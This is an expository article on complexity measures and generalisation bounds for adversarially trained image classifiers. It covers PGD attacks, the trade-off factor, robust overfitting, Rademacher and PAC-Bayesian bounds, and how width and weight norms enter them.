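# Complexity measures for adversarially trained neural networks: width, the trade-off factor and the robust generalisation gap

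## Adversarial training, generalisation gaps and complexity: the background

Adversarial training is a way of making a neural network, usually an image classifier, resistant to small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. An attacker who knows an ordinary network can usually make it mislabel an image with changes too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training helps a good deal, but the protection tends to be much stronger on the training images than on new ones. A complexity measure is a number that is meant to rise with this gap, computed either from a trained network or from the whole class of functions the network could have become. Researchers could use a good measure to predict the gap or compare network designs, or they could build it into the training.

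### Attacks and how to measure resistance to them

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly labelled image x as any valid image x′ within a distance ε of x that the network labels differently. The distance ε is called the attack radius. Most experiments measure it in the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, while some use the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of each colour channel.

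Nobody can search every image within the radius, so attacks follow the gradient. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point near x and repeats the step

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ loss(x′)) )

where α is a step size and Π moves the result back inside the allowed radius if it has strayed out. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the usual choice. They restarted it 100,000 times on individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

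Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly after such an attack, so it depends on the attack used. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean test images, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. PGD can also fail outright. Croce and Hein trace some failures to the fixed step size and others to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is very confident. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by a large constant can therefore make it look robust without changing any of its decisions. To address these failures, they developed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, a different gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. On more than 50 published models, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original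 papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. This problem also affects correlations between a complexity measure and a robust gap, since a weak attack can distort the training and test figures by different amounts.

### The training loss and its trade-off factor

Adversarial training runs the attack inside the training loop. Write L(x) for the loss on the clean image and L(x′) for the loss on the worst perturbed image that the attack finds. Yin and Ruan (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, minimise the average over the training set of

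(1 − λ) · L(x) + λ · L(x′)

where λ is the trade-off factor. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, write the loss as

L(x) + λ · [ L(x′) − L(x) ].

The two lines are equal, because multiplying out the bracket in the second and collecting the L(x) terms gives the first. With a clean loss of 0.5, an attacked loss of 1.7 and λ = 0.5, both give 1.1. Setting λ = 0 gives normal training, while λ = 1 removes the clean loss and leaves PGD adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues proposed it. The second form shows that λ weights the extra loss that the attack causes.

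TRADES, a method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, changes the penalty itself. With f(x) for the network's output and y for the true label, its loss is

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)).

The second term compares the output on the clean image with the output on the perturbed one, and the label does not enter. It therefore penalises any change of answer, even away from a wrong one, and so bears on what Wu and colleagues call perturbation stability. (Notation is a nuisance here. Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ, so their λ runs backwards, and Wu and colleagues write it as λ.)

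The trade-off factors λ and β are on different scales. At λ = 1 the clean loss is removed entirely, whereas at β = 6, a common setting for TRADES, it keeps its full weight and a different kind of penalty is added. β also has no upper limit that would mean "fully adversarial", so β = 6 does not represent six times as much adversarial training as λ = 1. Zhang and colleagues reported results for both methods on one CIFAR-10 architecture, with robust accuracy measured against a 20-step PGD attack. A network trained at λ = 1 had 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy. TRADES gave similar results at β = 1, with 88.64% and 49.14%, and reached 84.92% and 56.61% at β = 6. A larger factor puts more emphasis on robustness within either method, but λ and β values cannot be meaningfully plotted on the same axis.

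### Three gaps that share a name

The robust generalisation gap is a network's error (or loss) under attack on new data minus the same quantity on the training data. The clean generalisation gap is the same difference without the attack. The clean-risk difference is the clean test loss of an adversarially trained network minus that of a normally trained network with the same architecture. Yin and Ruan also require both networks to be trained on the same data for the same number of epochs. They call this quantity a "generalization gap", but it doesn't include training error, so the term doesn't have its usual meaning in their results.

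The example below uses invented accuracies, in per cent, and error rates instead of losses to keep the arithmetic simple. N is a normally trained network, and A, B and C are adversarially trained.

| Network | Clean, train | Clean, test | Attacked, train | Attacked, test | Robust gap | Clean gap | Clean-risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 100 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | – |
| A | 100 | 87 | 95 | 47 | 48 | 13 | 8 |
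| B | 100 | 84 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| C | 84 | 82 | 58 | 52 | 6 | 2 | 13 |

Among the three adversarially trained networks, A has the largest robust gap, B the largest clean gap, and C the largest clean-risk difference. A measure that rose from C to B to A would rank them in the same order as the robust gap and in the reverse order of the clean-risk difference. Network N has no robust gap because it fails under attack on training and test data alike, so a small gap can't be interpreted without also checking the accuracy.

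### The size of the robust gap, and robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks have been much more robust on their training data than on test data. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, cite early work with nearly 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set and 47% on the test set. They put the figures at about 80% and 60% after improvements published in 2020 and 2021. The gap therefore fell by about 33 points, from 53 to 20, with 13 of those points coming from higher test accuracy and 20 from lower training accuracy.

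The 47% figure also appears in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), where the network kept about 87% accuracy on clean test images, so the failure lay mostly in robustness. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same procedure left only a small gap. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 has too few images, and they proved a version of this for an artificial problem with two classes of points, each drawn from a Gaussian around its own centre in d dimensions. In the regime they study, a single example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error. To get a low error under an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε, every learning algorithm needs on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. Photographs don't follow this distribution, but because the result holds for any model, it suggests that part of the gap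 comes from the dataset. A measure computed from the weights could therefore rank networks trained on the same data and still be useless for comparing one dataset with another.

In normal training, test performance usually keeps improving, or at least does not get worse, when training continues after the network fits its training data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continuing adversarial training can instead make robust test performance worse, which they named robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training loss kept falling. They found robust overfitting on every dataset they tried, with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. On ImageNet, at radius 4/255, robust error rose from 62.7% to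 85.5%.

Early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that does best on held-out data, was the most effective single remedy. With 1,000 training images held out, Rice and colleagues got 46.9% robust error from a smaller network, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint picked by looking at the test set. Early stopping also brought plain PGD training level with TRADES, whose published result had relied on an early checkpoint, so some of the apparent difference between training methods came from when training was stopped. However, *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, a 2021 paper, points out that clean accuracy keeps improving with longer training, so an early checkpoint loses some clean accuracy.

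The cause of robust overfitting is less settled. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to excessive memorisation of one-hot labels, which put all the probability on a single class. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to low-quality examples. Training on the higher-quality half of the data produced almost no robust overfitting, whereas removing examples at random usually did not prevent it. These two accounts are fairly compatible, since a network could plausibly memorise poor images. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) instead attributes it to training examples whose loss stays small even under a strong attack. This is harder to reconcile with the data-quality account, because we would expect poor images to have large losses.

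Rice and colleagues also trained Wide ResNets of many widths. All of them showed robust overfitting, yet the lowest robust error reached during training kept falling as width increased. Longer training and greater width are both usually counted as more complexity, but here longer training hurt and greater width helped. A measure that simply rises with both will therefore have trouble predicting robust test error, and anyone testing a measure has to state which checkpoint they used.

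### Rademacher complexity

Much of the theory behind these measures starts from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. Each function in the class assigns a loss to each of n data points. Each point is given a random sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a function's total is the sum of its losses multiplied by these signs. The Rademacher complexity of the class on that sample is the largest total in the class, averaged over all draws of the signs and divided by n. A rich class has high complexity because it contains a good match for almost any pattern of signs.

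A simple example has two points and two functions, h₁ with losses (1, 0) on the points and h₂ with losses (0, 1).

| Signs | Total for h₁ | Total for h₂ | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +, − | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −, + | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −, − | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column averages 1/2, and dividing by n = 2 gives a complexity of 1/4. If the class contained only h₁, the totals would cancel and the complexity would be 0. If the class also included the functions with losses (0, 0) and (1, 1), it would contain every pattern of zeros and ones, and the complexity would rise to 1/2, the maximum for losses between 0 and 1.

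The reason to care is a bound that Xiao and colleagues take from Bartlett and Mendelson's work of 2002. If losses lie between 0 and C, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every function in the class at once,

expected loss on new data ≤ average training loss + 2 · (Rademacher complexity) + 3C · √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

The same inequality applies to the robust gap when each loss is replaced by the worst loss within the attack radius. The middle term is then the adversarial Rademacher complexity.

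With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018, or less than two percentage points. To allow for the 53-point robust gap of the early networks, the complexity term must therefore be at least about 0.26, more than half of its ceiling of 0.5. At the ceiling, the bound on the error on new data exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. Large networks can fit even random labels, so a class that contains every setting of their weights sits at or near the ceiling. Theorists therefore shrink the class, typically to networks whose weight norms stay below some limit, which is how norms became complexity measures.

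The bound has two limitations for prediction. It is an upper limit, so a network with high complexity may still have a small gap. It also requires a bounded loss, and cross-entropy, which most people use for training, is unbounded. Yin and Ruan acknowledge this but still study the Rademacher complexity of cross-entropy as an indicator of the gap, although the bound's guarantee does not apply.

### Width and the weight norms

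For a fully connected network, width is the number of units in a hidden layer, which Yin and Ruan vary from 50 to 5,000. Xiao and colleagues define the width h in their bound as the size of the largest layer, including the input, so h can stay the same when the hidden layers get wider. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, so h is 3,072 whether the hidden layers have 1,000 units or 3,000.

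Convolutional networks have channels in place of units. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, took a residual network whose three groups of layers have 16, 32 and 64 channels and multiplied each number by a widening factor k. WRN-34-10 is a Wide ResNet with 34 convolutional layers and k = 10, so its groups have 160, 320 and 640 channels. The number of parameters grows with the square of k. A 40-layer network has 0.6 million parameters at k = 1, 2.2 million at k = 2 and 35.7 million at k = 8. Adversarial training seems to need some of this extra size. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same label, although normal training worked on the same networks.

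The weight norms are easiest to see on a small case. Take a layer with two inputs and two hidden units and the weight matrix

W = [ 3 0 ; 4 5 ]

in which each row holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit. The Frobenius norm is the root of the summed squares, √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.07. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. To get it, compute WᵀW = [ 25 20 ; 20 25 ], whose eigenvalues are 45 and 5, and take the root of the larger one: √45 ≈ 6.71. (The vector (1, 1) achieves it. W sends it to (3, 9), which is 6.71 times as long.)

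The path norm is computed over a whole network, so we add a single output with weights 2 and 1 from the two hidden units. Each path runs from an input through a hidden unit to the output. We square the weights along each path, multiply them, and add up the products, which gives 9·4 + 0·4 + 16·1 + 25·1 = 77.

The spectral and Frobenius norms can depend on width differently. The h × h identity matrix, which passes h numbers through unchanged, has spectral norm 1 for every h, but its Frobenius norm is √h. A measure based on the Frobenius norm can therefore grow as a layer gets wider, even if the layer doesn't stretch its inputs.

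They also differ in how they treat changes to the weights that leave the function the same. If the hidden units are ReLUs, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, we can multiply the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10 without changing the network's output on any input, attacked or not. The path norm is still 77, but the product of the two layers' Frobenius norms roughly doubles, from 15.8 to 31.3, as does the product of their spectral norms, from 15.0 to 30.9. The Fisher–Rao norm, on which Yin and Ruan build their measure, is like the path norm in that it does not change under such a rescaling.

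## What norm-based bounds say about width and attack strength

Upper bounds on adversarial Rademacher complexity are one way to connect a network's weight norms with its robust generalisation gap. Take a class of networks f, a loss L, n training images x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, and random signs σ₁, …, σₙ. The adversarial Rademacher complexity is

The empirical Rademacher complexity of the adversarial loss is (1/n) · average over signs of { max over f of Σ σᵢ · [ max over x′ within ε of xᵢ of L(f(x′), yᵢ) ] }.

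The only difference from ordinary Rademacher complexity is the inner maximum over x′. For a linear classifier, this maximum has a simple formula, so the effect of the attack can be derived almost exactly. Deep networks have no such formula, so a bound for them took several more years.

### The linear case

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, start with a classifier that predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, where d is the number of inputs and the label y is +1 or −1. The product y⟨w, x⟩ is called the margin. It is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss falls as it grows, so the attacker wants to make it as small as possible. Under an ℓ∞ attack each input can move by up to ε regardless of what the others do. The attacker therefore moves every input by the full ε in the harmful direction, which lowers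 the margin by ε|w_j| for input j. Adding these up gives

smallest margin = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. For example, with w = (3, −1), x = (1, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.2, the attacker moves x to (0.8, 1.2), and the margin drops from 2 to 2 − 0.2 · 4 = 1.2.

The next step is to put this into the definition of complexity. A standard contraction inequality lets us work with margins instead of losses, at the cost of a constant factor. Suppose the class contains every w whose ℓp norm is at most W, and write S for the sum of the random signs. The total that we have to maximise over w is then

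Σ σᵢyᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ · S.

The first part is the same as it would be without an attack, since σᵢyᵢ is another random sign. The second part comes from the attack. When S is negative, this part is positive and is largest for the w with the largest ℓ1 norm in the class. That norm is W · d^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and it is reached when all the weights have the same size. When S is positive, the attack can only lower the total. Since |S| averages at most √n, dividing by n gives an extra term of order εW · d^(1/q)/√n.

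Yin and colleagues prove that this is the right size. With R for the ordinary complexity, the adversarial complexity is at most

R + εW · d^(1/q)/√n

and at least the larger of R and c · εW · d^(1/q)/√n, for some constant c between 0 and 1. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, quote a sharper version from Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, in which the upper bound's extra term is half as large. (The half makes sense, because S is negative only half the time.) An attack can therefore never make the class less complex. Khim and Loh found a similar upper bound for linear classifiers at about the same time, but without the matching lower bound.

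By contrast, Cullina and colleagues proved that the VC dimension of linear classifiers, another classical measure of complexity, does not increase under attack. Yin and colleagues point out that this result does not explain the large robust generalisation gaps seen in practice.

### Why an ℓ1 limit removes the dimension

If we limit the ℓ2 norm of the weights, then p = q = 2 and the extra term grows with √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. If we limit the ℓ1 norm instead, then p = 1, q is infinite and d^(1/q) = 1, so the term no longer depends on the dimension. This is because, in the formula for the smallest margin, an ℓ∞ attack reduces the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so limiting ‖w‖₁ limits the damage directly. An ℓ2 limit controls the damage less well. With four inputs, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both have ℓ2 norm 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 2, so the same attack reduces the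 second classifier's margin by twice as much.

For the same W, however, the ℓ1 limit allows far fewer classifiers than the ℓ2 limit. If a problem needs a classifier that spreads its weight over thousands of pixels, W must increase by up to a factor of √d for the class to include it. The bound then depends on the dimension again, through W. An ℓ1 limit should help most when a classifier that uses few inputs is accurate enough, but experiments with an ℓ1 penalty are needed to test whether it helps in practice.

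Yin and colleagues also tested the dependence on dimension. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images at the original size of 784 pixels, a reduced size of 196 and an enlarged size of 3,136, rescaling the pixel values so that every image kept the same ℓ2 norm. The robust gap increased with the dimension, which agrees with the theory, but the test does not fully separate dimension from attack radius. To enlarge an image, they replaced each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. For a linear classifier, the enlarged problem at radius ε is in effect the original problem at radius 2ε, because the pixel values have halved and the radius has not. The results for the enlarged images could equally well be evidence that the gap grows with the radius.

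The dimension also matters for neural networks. For networks whose layers' spectral norms multiply to at most r, Yin and colleagues show that the adversarial complexity is at least a constant times

r · ( ‖X‖_F/n + ε√(d/n) ),

where ‖X‖_F is the root of the summed squared input values over the whole training set. They contrast this with an existing upper bound for networks without an attack, from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, in which the dimension appears explicitly only in a logarithm. The lower bound applies to the class as a whole, so an individual network in the class can still have a small robust gap.

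### Why the usual proof fails for deep networks

Without an attack, theorists can bound the complexity of a deep network by removing one layer at a time, a technique called layer peeling. Suppose a network has l layers of weights, and layer j has a Frobenius norm of at most M_j. The last layer can enlarge a signed sum by a factor of at most M_l, and the ReLUs before it cost another factor of 2. The complexity of the l-layer class is therefore at most 2M_l times the complexity of the class with l − 1 layers. Repeating this down to the first layer gives a bound of order

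B · 2^l · M₁M₂⋯M_l / √n,

where B is the largest norm of any training input. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved this in 2015, and Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir later reduced the factor 2^l to √l. Neither bound contains the width, except in so far as wider layers have larger norms.

Each peeling step compares two classes on the same n inputs. The attacker of an l-layer network uses all l layers to choose the perturbed images, so removing the last layer leaves a smaller network with images chosen to attack the larger one. But the adversarial complexity of the smaller class involves images chosen to attack the smaller network. These will usually be different, so the step from l − 1 layers to l fails under attack.

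One way around this is to analyse the optimal attack directly, as Awasthi and colleagues did for two-layer networks, but the calculation becomes intractable for deeper ones. Another is to replace the worst-case loss with something easier to analyse. Khim and Loh moved the maximisation inside the network, layer by layer. Yin and colleagues used a computable upper bound on the loss of a network with one hidden layer. Gao and Wang (2021) used the images produced by a one-step gradient attack, but had to assume that the gradient never falls below some positive κ. Their bound grows without limit as κ approaches zero.

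Xiao and colleagues object that such bounds concern the substitute loss, so they cannot bound the robust generalisation gap. This seems right, although it is a little harsh on the first two, because a substitute that is always at least as large as the true worst-case loss still gives a valid bound on robust test error. But the bound does not relate that error to the robust training error that adversarial training reduces.

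### One image for two networks

Xiao and colleagues, who first posted their proof in 2022, use covering numbers instead of peeling. A cover of a class is a finite list of networks such that every network in the class behaves almost like one on the list. If a short list is enough, the class has low complexity. Dudley's integral, a standard result, converts the length of the list into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

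To build such a list for attacked networks, we have to compare the worst-case losses of two networks, each with its own worst image. Xiao and colleagues show that comparing the networks on a single image is enough. Suppose that, within the attack radius of some training image, network A has a worst loss of 1.7 and network B has a worst loss of 1.2. On the image where A's loss is 1.7, B's loss is at most 1.2, so the two losses on that image differ by at least 0.5, the difference between the worst-case losses. Xiao and colleagues call this image an intermediate adversarial example. The argument doesn't depend on a formula for the attack, and it holds for networks of any depth.

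For a fixed image, we can turn one network into the other by swapping one layer at a time. If the two versions of layer j differ by at most δ_j in Frobenius norm, swapping them changes the output by at most δ_j times the product of the other layers' norm limits and the norm of the image. For the simplest attacks, the image's norm is at most B + ε, so the bound depends on the attack radius ε. Adding the bounds for all l swaps limits the total difference between the two networks' outputs. We therefore only need to cover each layer's set of allowed weight matrices, which doesn't depend on the images.

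Width enters the bound through the number of matrices needed to approximate a layer's possible weights. A layer with h inputs and h outputs has h² weights. A list of (3M/δ)^(h²) matrices is long enough to include one within δ of every matrix whose Frobenius norm is at most M. The logarithm of that number is proportional to h², and Dudley's integral takes its square root, so the final bound has an explicit factor of h, roughly the square root of the number of weights per layer.

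### Reading the bound

For a fully connected network with a single output, the result is

adversarial Rademacher complexity ≤ constant · (B + ε) · h · √(l log l) · M₁M₂⋯M_l / √n.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | largest norm of any training input, measured in the attack's norm |
| ε | attack radius |
| h | size of the largest layer, counting the input as a layer |
| l | number of layers of weights |
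| M_j | upper limit on the Frobenius norm of layer j |
| n | number of training examples |

This form of the bound assumes that the slopes of the loss and the activation function never exceed 1, which holds for ReLU activations, and that the attack uses an ℓp norm with p ≤ 2. For an ℓ∞ attack, the bound has an additional factor of √d, the same dimension dependence as in the linear case.

The attack radius ε has little direct effect on the bound. Under an ℓ∞ attack, B is the largest pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255, the usual value for CIFAR-10, then B + ε is about 1.03. Raising ε from zero to 8/255 therefore increases the bound by about 3% if the norms stay the same. Any large effect of attack strength on the bound must come from larger weights.

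Width affects the bound explicitly through the factor h and indirectly through the norms, because a wider layer usually has a larger Frobenius norm. The short formula can hide the explicit effect, because h also counts the input. The full formula replaces h√l with the square root of the total number of weights. For a network with a CIFAR-10 image as input, two hidden layers and one output, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units per hidden layer raises this root from about 2,018 to about 3,185, an increase of 58%.

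The bound depends on the product of the layer norms, which can dominate everything else in it. Doubling the norm of one layer doubles the bound, and doubling the norm of every layer in a ten-layer network multiplies it by 1,024.

The trade-off factor λ does not appear in the formula for the bound, which holds for every network within the norm limits, whether it was trained normally, adversarially or not at all. Weighting adversarial training more heavily can change the bound only through the norms of the trained weights. The version for several classes also divides by a margin γ, the amount by which the correct class's output exceeds the next highest, so training can change that bound through γ as well. Dividing by γ makes sense because multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 increases both the product of norms and the margin tenfold but leaves the network's decisions unchanged.

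Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for some activation function and some dataset, the complexity is at least a constant times (B + ε) · M₁M₂⋯M_l/√n. Any general bound in terms of Frobenius norms must therefore include the radius and the product of the norms. The factors h and √(l log l) do not appear in this lower bound, so they may be a by-product of the upper bound's proof. The lower bound uses a linear network in which only one unit per hidden layer contributes to the output, so the network's width has no effect.

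### Bounds built on spectral norms

*Bridging the Gap* removes most of the bound's explicit dependence on width by using a different kind of cover. In Bartlett and colleagues' proof for unattacked networks, a layer's cover is a list of matrices that only has to work for the fixed inputs reaching that layer. *Bridging the Gap* introduces a uniform cover, a list that works for every input up to a given size at once, so the list stays as accurate when an attacker changes the images within that limit.

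The construction treats a weight matrix as a weighted mixture of matrices that each have a single non-zero entry. An average of k such matrices can approximate the original, and the required k depends on the sum of the absolute weights and the magnitude of the input. For a layer with m outputs and d inputs, there are 2dm of these matrices to choose from, so there are at most (2dm)^k possible averages. The logarithm of this number is k · log(2dm), so the layer's dimensions appear only inside a logarithm.

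Write s_j for the spectral norm of layer j and a_j for the sum of its absolute weights. Up to constants and logarithms, the resulting bound is

B̃ · s₁s₂⋯s_l · [ Σ (a_j/s_j)^(2/3) ]^(3/2) / √n,

where B̃ is the largest size of an attacked input. Under an ℓ∞ attack, B̃ includes a term ε√d, so the cost of the dimension remains. The form matches Bartlett and colleagues' bound for normal training, which is the gap that the title refers to. Some width dependence also survives inside a_j, because a wider layer has more weights to add up.

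PAC-Bayesian bounds reach a similar place by another route. They start by adding random noise to the trained weights. If a network keeps nearly the same outputs under a lot of noise, its exact weights matter less, and the bound on its gap is smaller. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2018) used this idea for normal training and obtained a bound of order

(B/γ) · s₁s₂⋯s_l · √( l² · h · log(lh) · Σ (‖W_j‖_F²/s_j²) / n ),

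where ‖W_j‖_F is the Frobenius norm of layer j. The explicit h is there because the spectral norm of a random noise matrix grows with its width, so each weight in a wide layer can tolerate less noise.

Farnia, Zhang and Tse extended PAC-Bayesian spectral-norm bounds to adversarial training in 2018. Yin and colleagues describe that setting as weaker, since it assumes that the learner knows the attacker's algorithm. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) instead bounds how much the worst-case output under attack can change when the weights change. The standard proof can then carry over to robust generalisation for several kinds of attack and architecture.

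### A worked example at initialisation

The difference between these bounds is easiest to see in an untrained network. He initialisation, a common way to set the starting weights of ReLU networks, draws each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/h, where h is the number of inputs to the layer. A square layer has h² weights, so its squared weights sum to about h² · 2/h = 2h, and its Frobenius norm is about √(2h). The spectral norm of a large random matrix of this kind is about 2√h times the standard deviation of its entries, or 2√h · √(2/h) = 2√2 ≈ 2.8.

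| Width h | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Product of three Frobenius norms | Product of three spectral norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.1 | 2.8 | 2,828 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 2.8 | 89,443 | 23 |
| 4,000 | 89.4 | 2.8 | 715,542 | 23 |

These networks have learned nothing, and their layers stretch inputs by about the same maximum factor at every width. The product of Frobenius norms is still about 250 times larger in the widest network than in the narrowest.

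Now take h = 1,000, three layers and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The factor √(l log l) is about 1.8 and √n is about 224, so the bound of Xiao and colleagues comes to

1,000 · 1.8 · 89,443 / 224 ≈ 7 × 10⁵,

multiplied by B + ε and by the constant. For the bound of *Bridging the Gap* we also need the sum of the absolute weights in each layer, which is about 1.13 · h^(3/2), or 36,000. The next table compares the three bounds, leaving out constants and the size of the input and setting γ = 1. The PAC-Bayesian row uses the formula for normal training.

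| Bound | Width written in the formula | Value at h = 1,000 | Effect of going from 1,000 to 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | h | 7 × 10⁵ | × 32 |
| *Bridging the Gap* | logarithm only | 7 × 10³, before logarithms | × 8, before logarithms |
| PAC-Bayesian, normal training | √(h log h) | 7 × 10² | × 4.3 |

The bounds' growth rates are more informative than their values, because the missing constants and logarithms could easily change the order of the values. For a network with l layers, the bound of Xiao and colleagues grows as h^(1 + l/2) at initialisation, so with ten layers a fourfold increase in width multiplies it by about 4,000. The growth rates of the other two don't depend on depth, apart from logarithms. *Bridging the Gap* has the weakest explicit dependence on width of the three, yet in this example its bound grows faster than the PAC-Bayesian bound, because it includes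 the sum of absolute weights, which increases quickly with width.

### When a bound is far above 100%

Theorists call a bound vacuous when it is weaker than what we know without it. For losses between 0 and 1 the ceiling is 0.5, so a value of 7 × 10⁵ is far into vacuous territory. The bound shrinks only as 1/√n, so bringing it down to 0.5 with the same norms would take about 10¹⁷ training images, even with B + ε = 1 and the constant left out. Including the constant, which is 24, would raise that number further.

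These bounds remain very large after training. Xiao and colleagues report values above 10⁹ for VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* reports the same figure for its own experiments and describes finding smaller norm-based bounds as an open problem for both normal and adversarial training. Practitioners cannot use any of these bounds to predict whether a trained network's robust gap will be 5 points or 50.

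The usual reply is that a bound can be far too large and still rank networks correctly. Xiao and colleagues argue along these lines. They treat each gap as proportional to C · W, where C collects the factors that training does not change, such as n, h and ε, and W is the product of the trained layers' norms divided by the margin. They take C for clean gaps from the bound of Golowich and colleagues, and a larger C for robust gaps from their own bound. Their main example is VGG-19, a 19-layer network, on CIFAR-10.

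| Training | Gap | Size of the gap (percentage points) | Factors in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Clean | 10.45 | clean C, normal W |
| Adversarial | Clean | 26.34 | clean C, adversarial W |
| Adversarial | Robust | 58.90 | robust C, adversarial W |
| Normal | Robust | 0 | robust C, normal W |

W was larger after adversarial training in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, so the first three rows are in the order the bounds suggest. The last row is not, but they reasonably disregard it because the normally trained network, like network N in the earlier example, failed on every attacked image.

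The step from the second row to the third is weaker evidence than it looks. Xiao and colleagues attribute the increase from 26.34 to 58.90 to the larger C and point to its dependence on ε, but ε contributes only a few per cent to C here. Almost all of the difference between the two values of C comes from the factor h, which is absent from the bound of Golowich and colleagues and may be a by-product of the newer proof. This factor would also make C hundreds or thousands of times larger, while the measured gap slightly more than doubled. The comparison between the first two rows is fairer, because both use the same C and only the trained weights differ.

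The reply is therefore most plausible for networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data and attacked at the same radius. All the large constants then cancel, leaving the product of the norms divided by the margin. Even so, the bounds do not guarantee the ranking. A network with a bound of 10⁶ could have a robust gap of 30 points while one with a bound of 10⁷ has a gap of 20, and both bounds would still hold. Only measurements on trained networks, including rank correlations over many of them, can show whether the order tends to be right.

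Rescaling a single ReLU unit can also change the products of both the Frobenius and the spectral norms without changing the network's outputs or margins, as in the small example with W = [ 3 0 ; 4 5 ]. Norm products can therefore rank two networks differently even when they behave identically on every input. Comparing networks of different widths is harder still because the constants in the bounds no longer cancel. The same fourfold widening at initialisation multiplies the three bounds by factors ranging from about 4 to 32.

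## Measuring weight norms as adversarial training gets stronger

Training can change the norm-based bounds mainly through the product of the layers' norms divided by the margin. Only experiments can show whether this ratio rises as adversarial training gets stronger, and whether the generalisation gap rises with it. The answer depends a good deal on how researchers measure the norms, the gap and the training strength.

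### Computing a norm product

The product is calculated by multiplying together the weight norms of every convolutional and fully connected layer in the saved network. It excludes biases and activation functions. Adding the logarithms of the norms is usually easier, because small changes compound over many layers. If every layer's norm in a 19-layer network rises by 10%, the product becomes about six times as large.

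A convolutional layer applies a small kernel of weights at every position in the image, so the layer's full matrix repeats each weight many times. We can measure the Frobenius norm of either the kernel or the full matrix, as long as we use the same one throughout. On a 32 × 32 grid, the full matrix's norm is about √1024 = 32 times the kernel's, and this factor is the same for every network with the same architecture. The spectral norm has no such fixed factor, so we need an algorithm that handles the whole layer, such as the one Sedghi, Gupta and Long published in 2018.

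The plain product of spectral norms is also the wrong formula for a residual network, because each block adds its input to its output. If a block's two layers each have a spectral norm of 0.5, the block contributes 0.25 to the product but can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 1.25.

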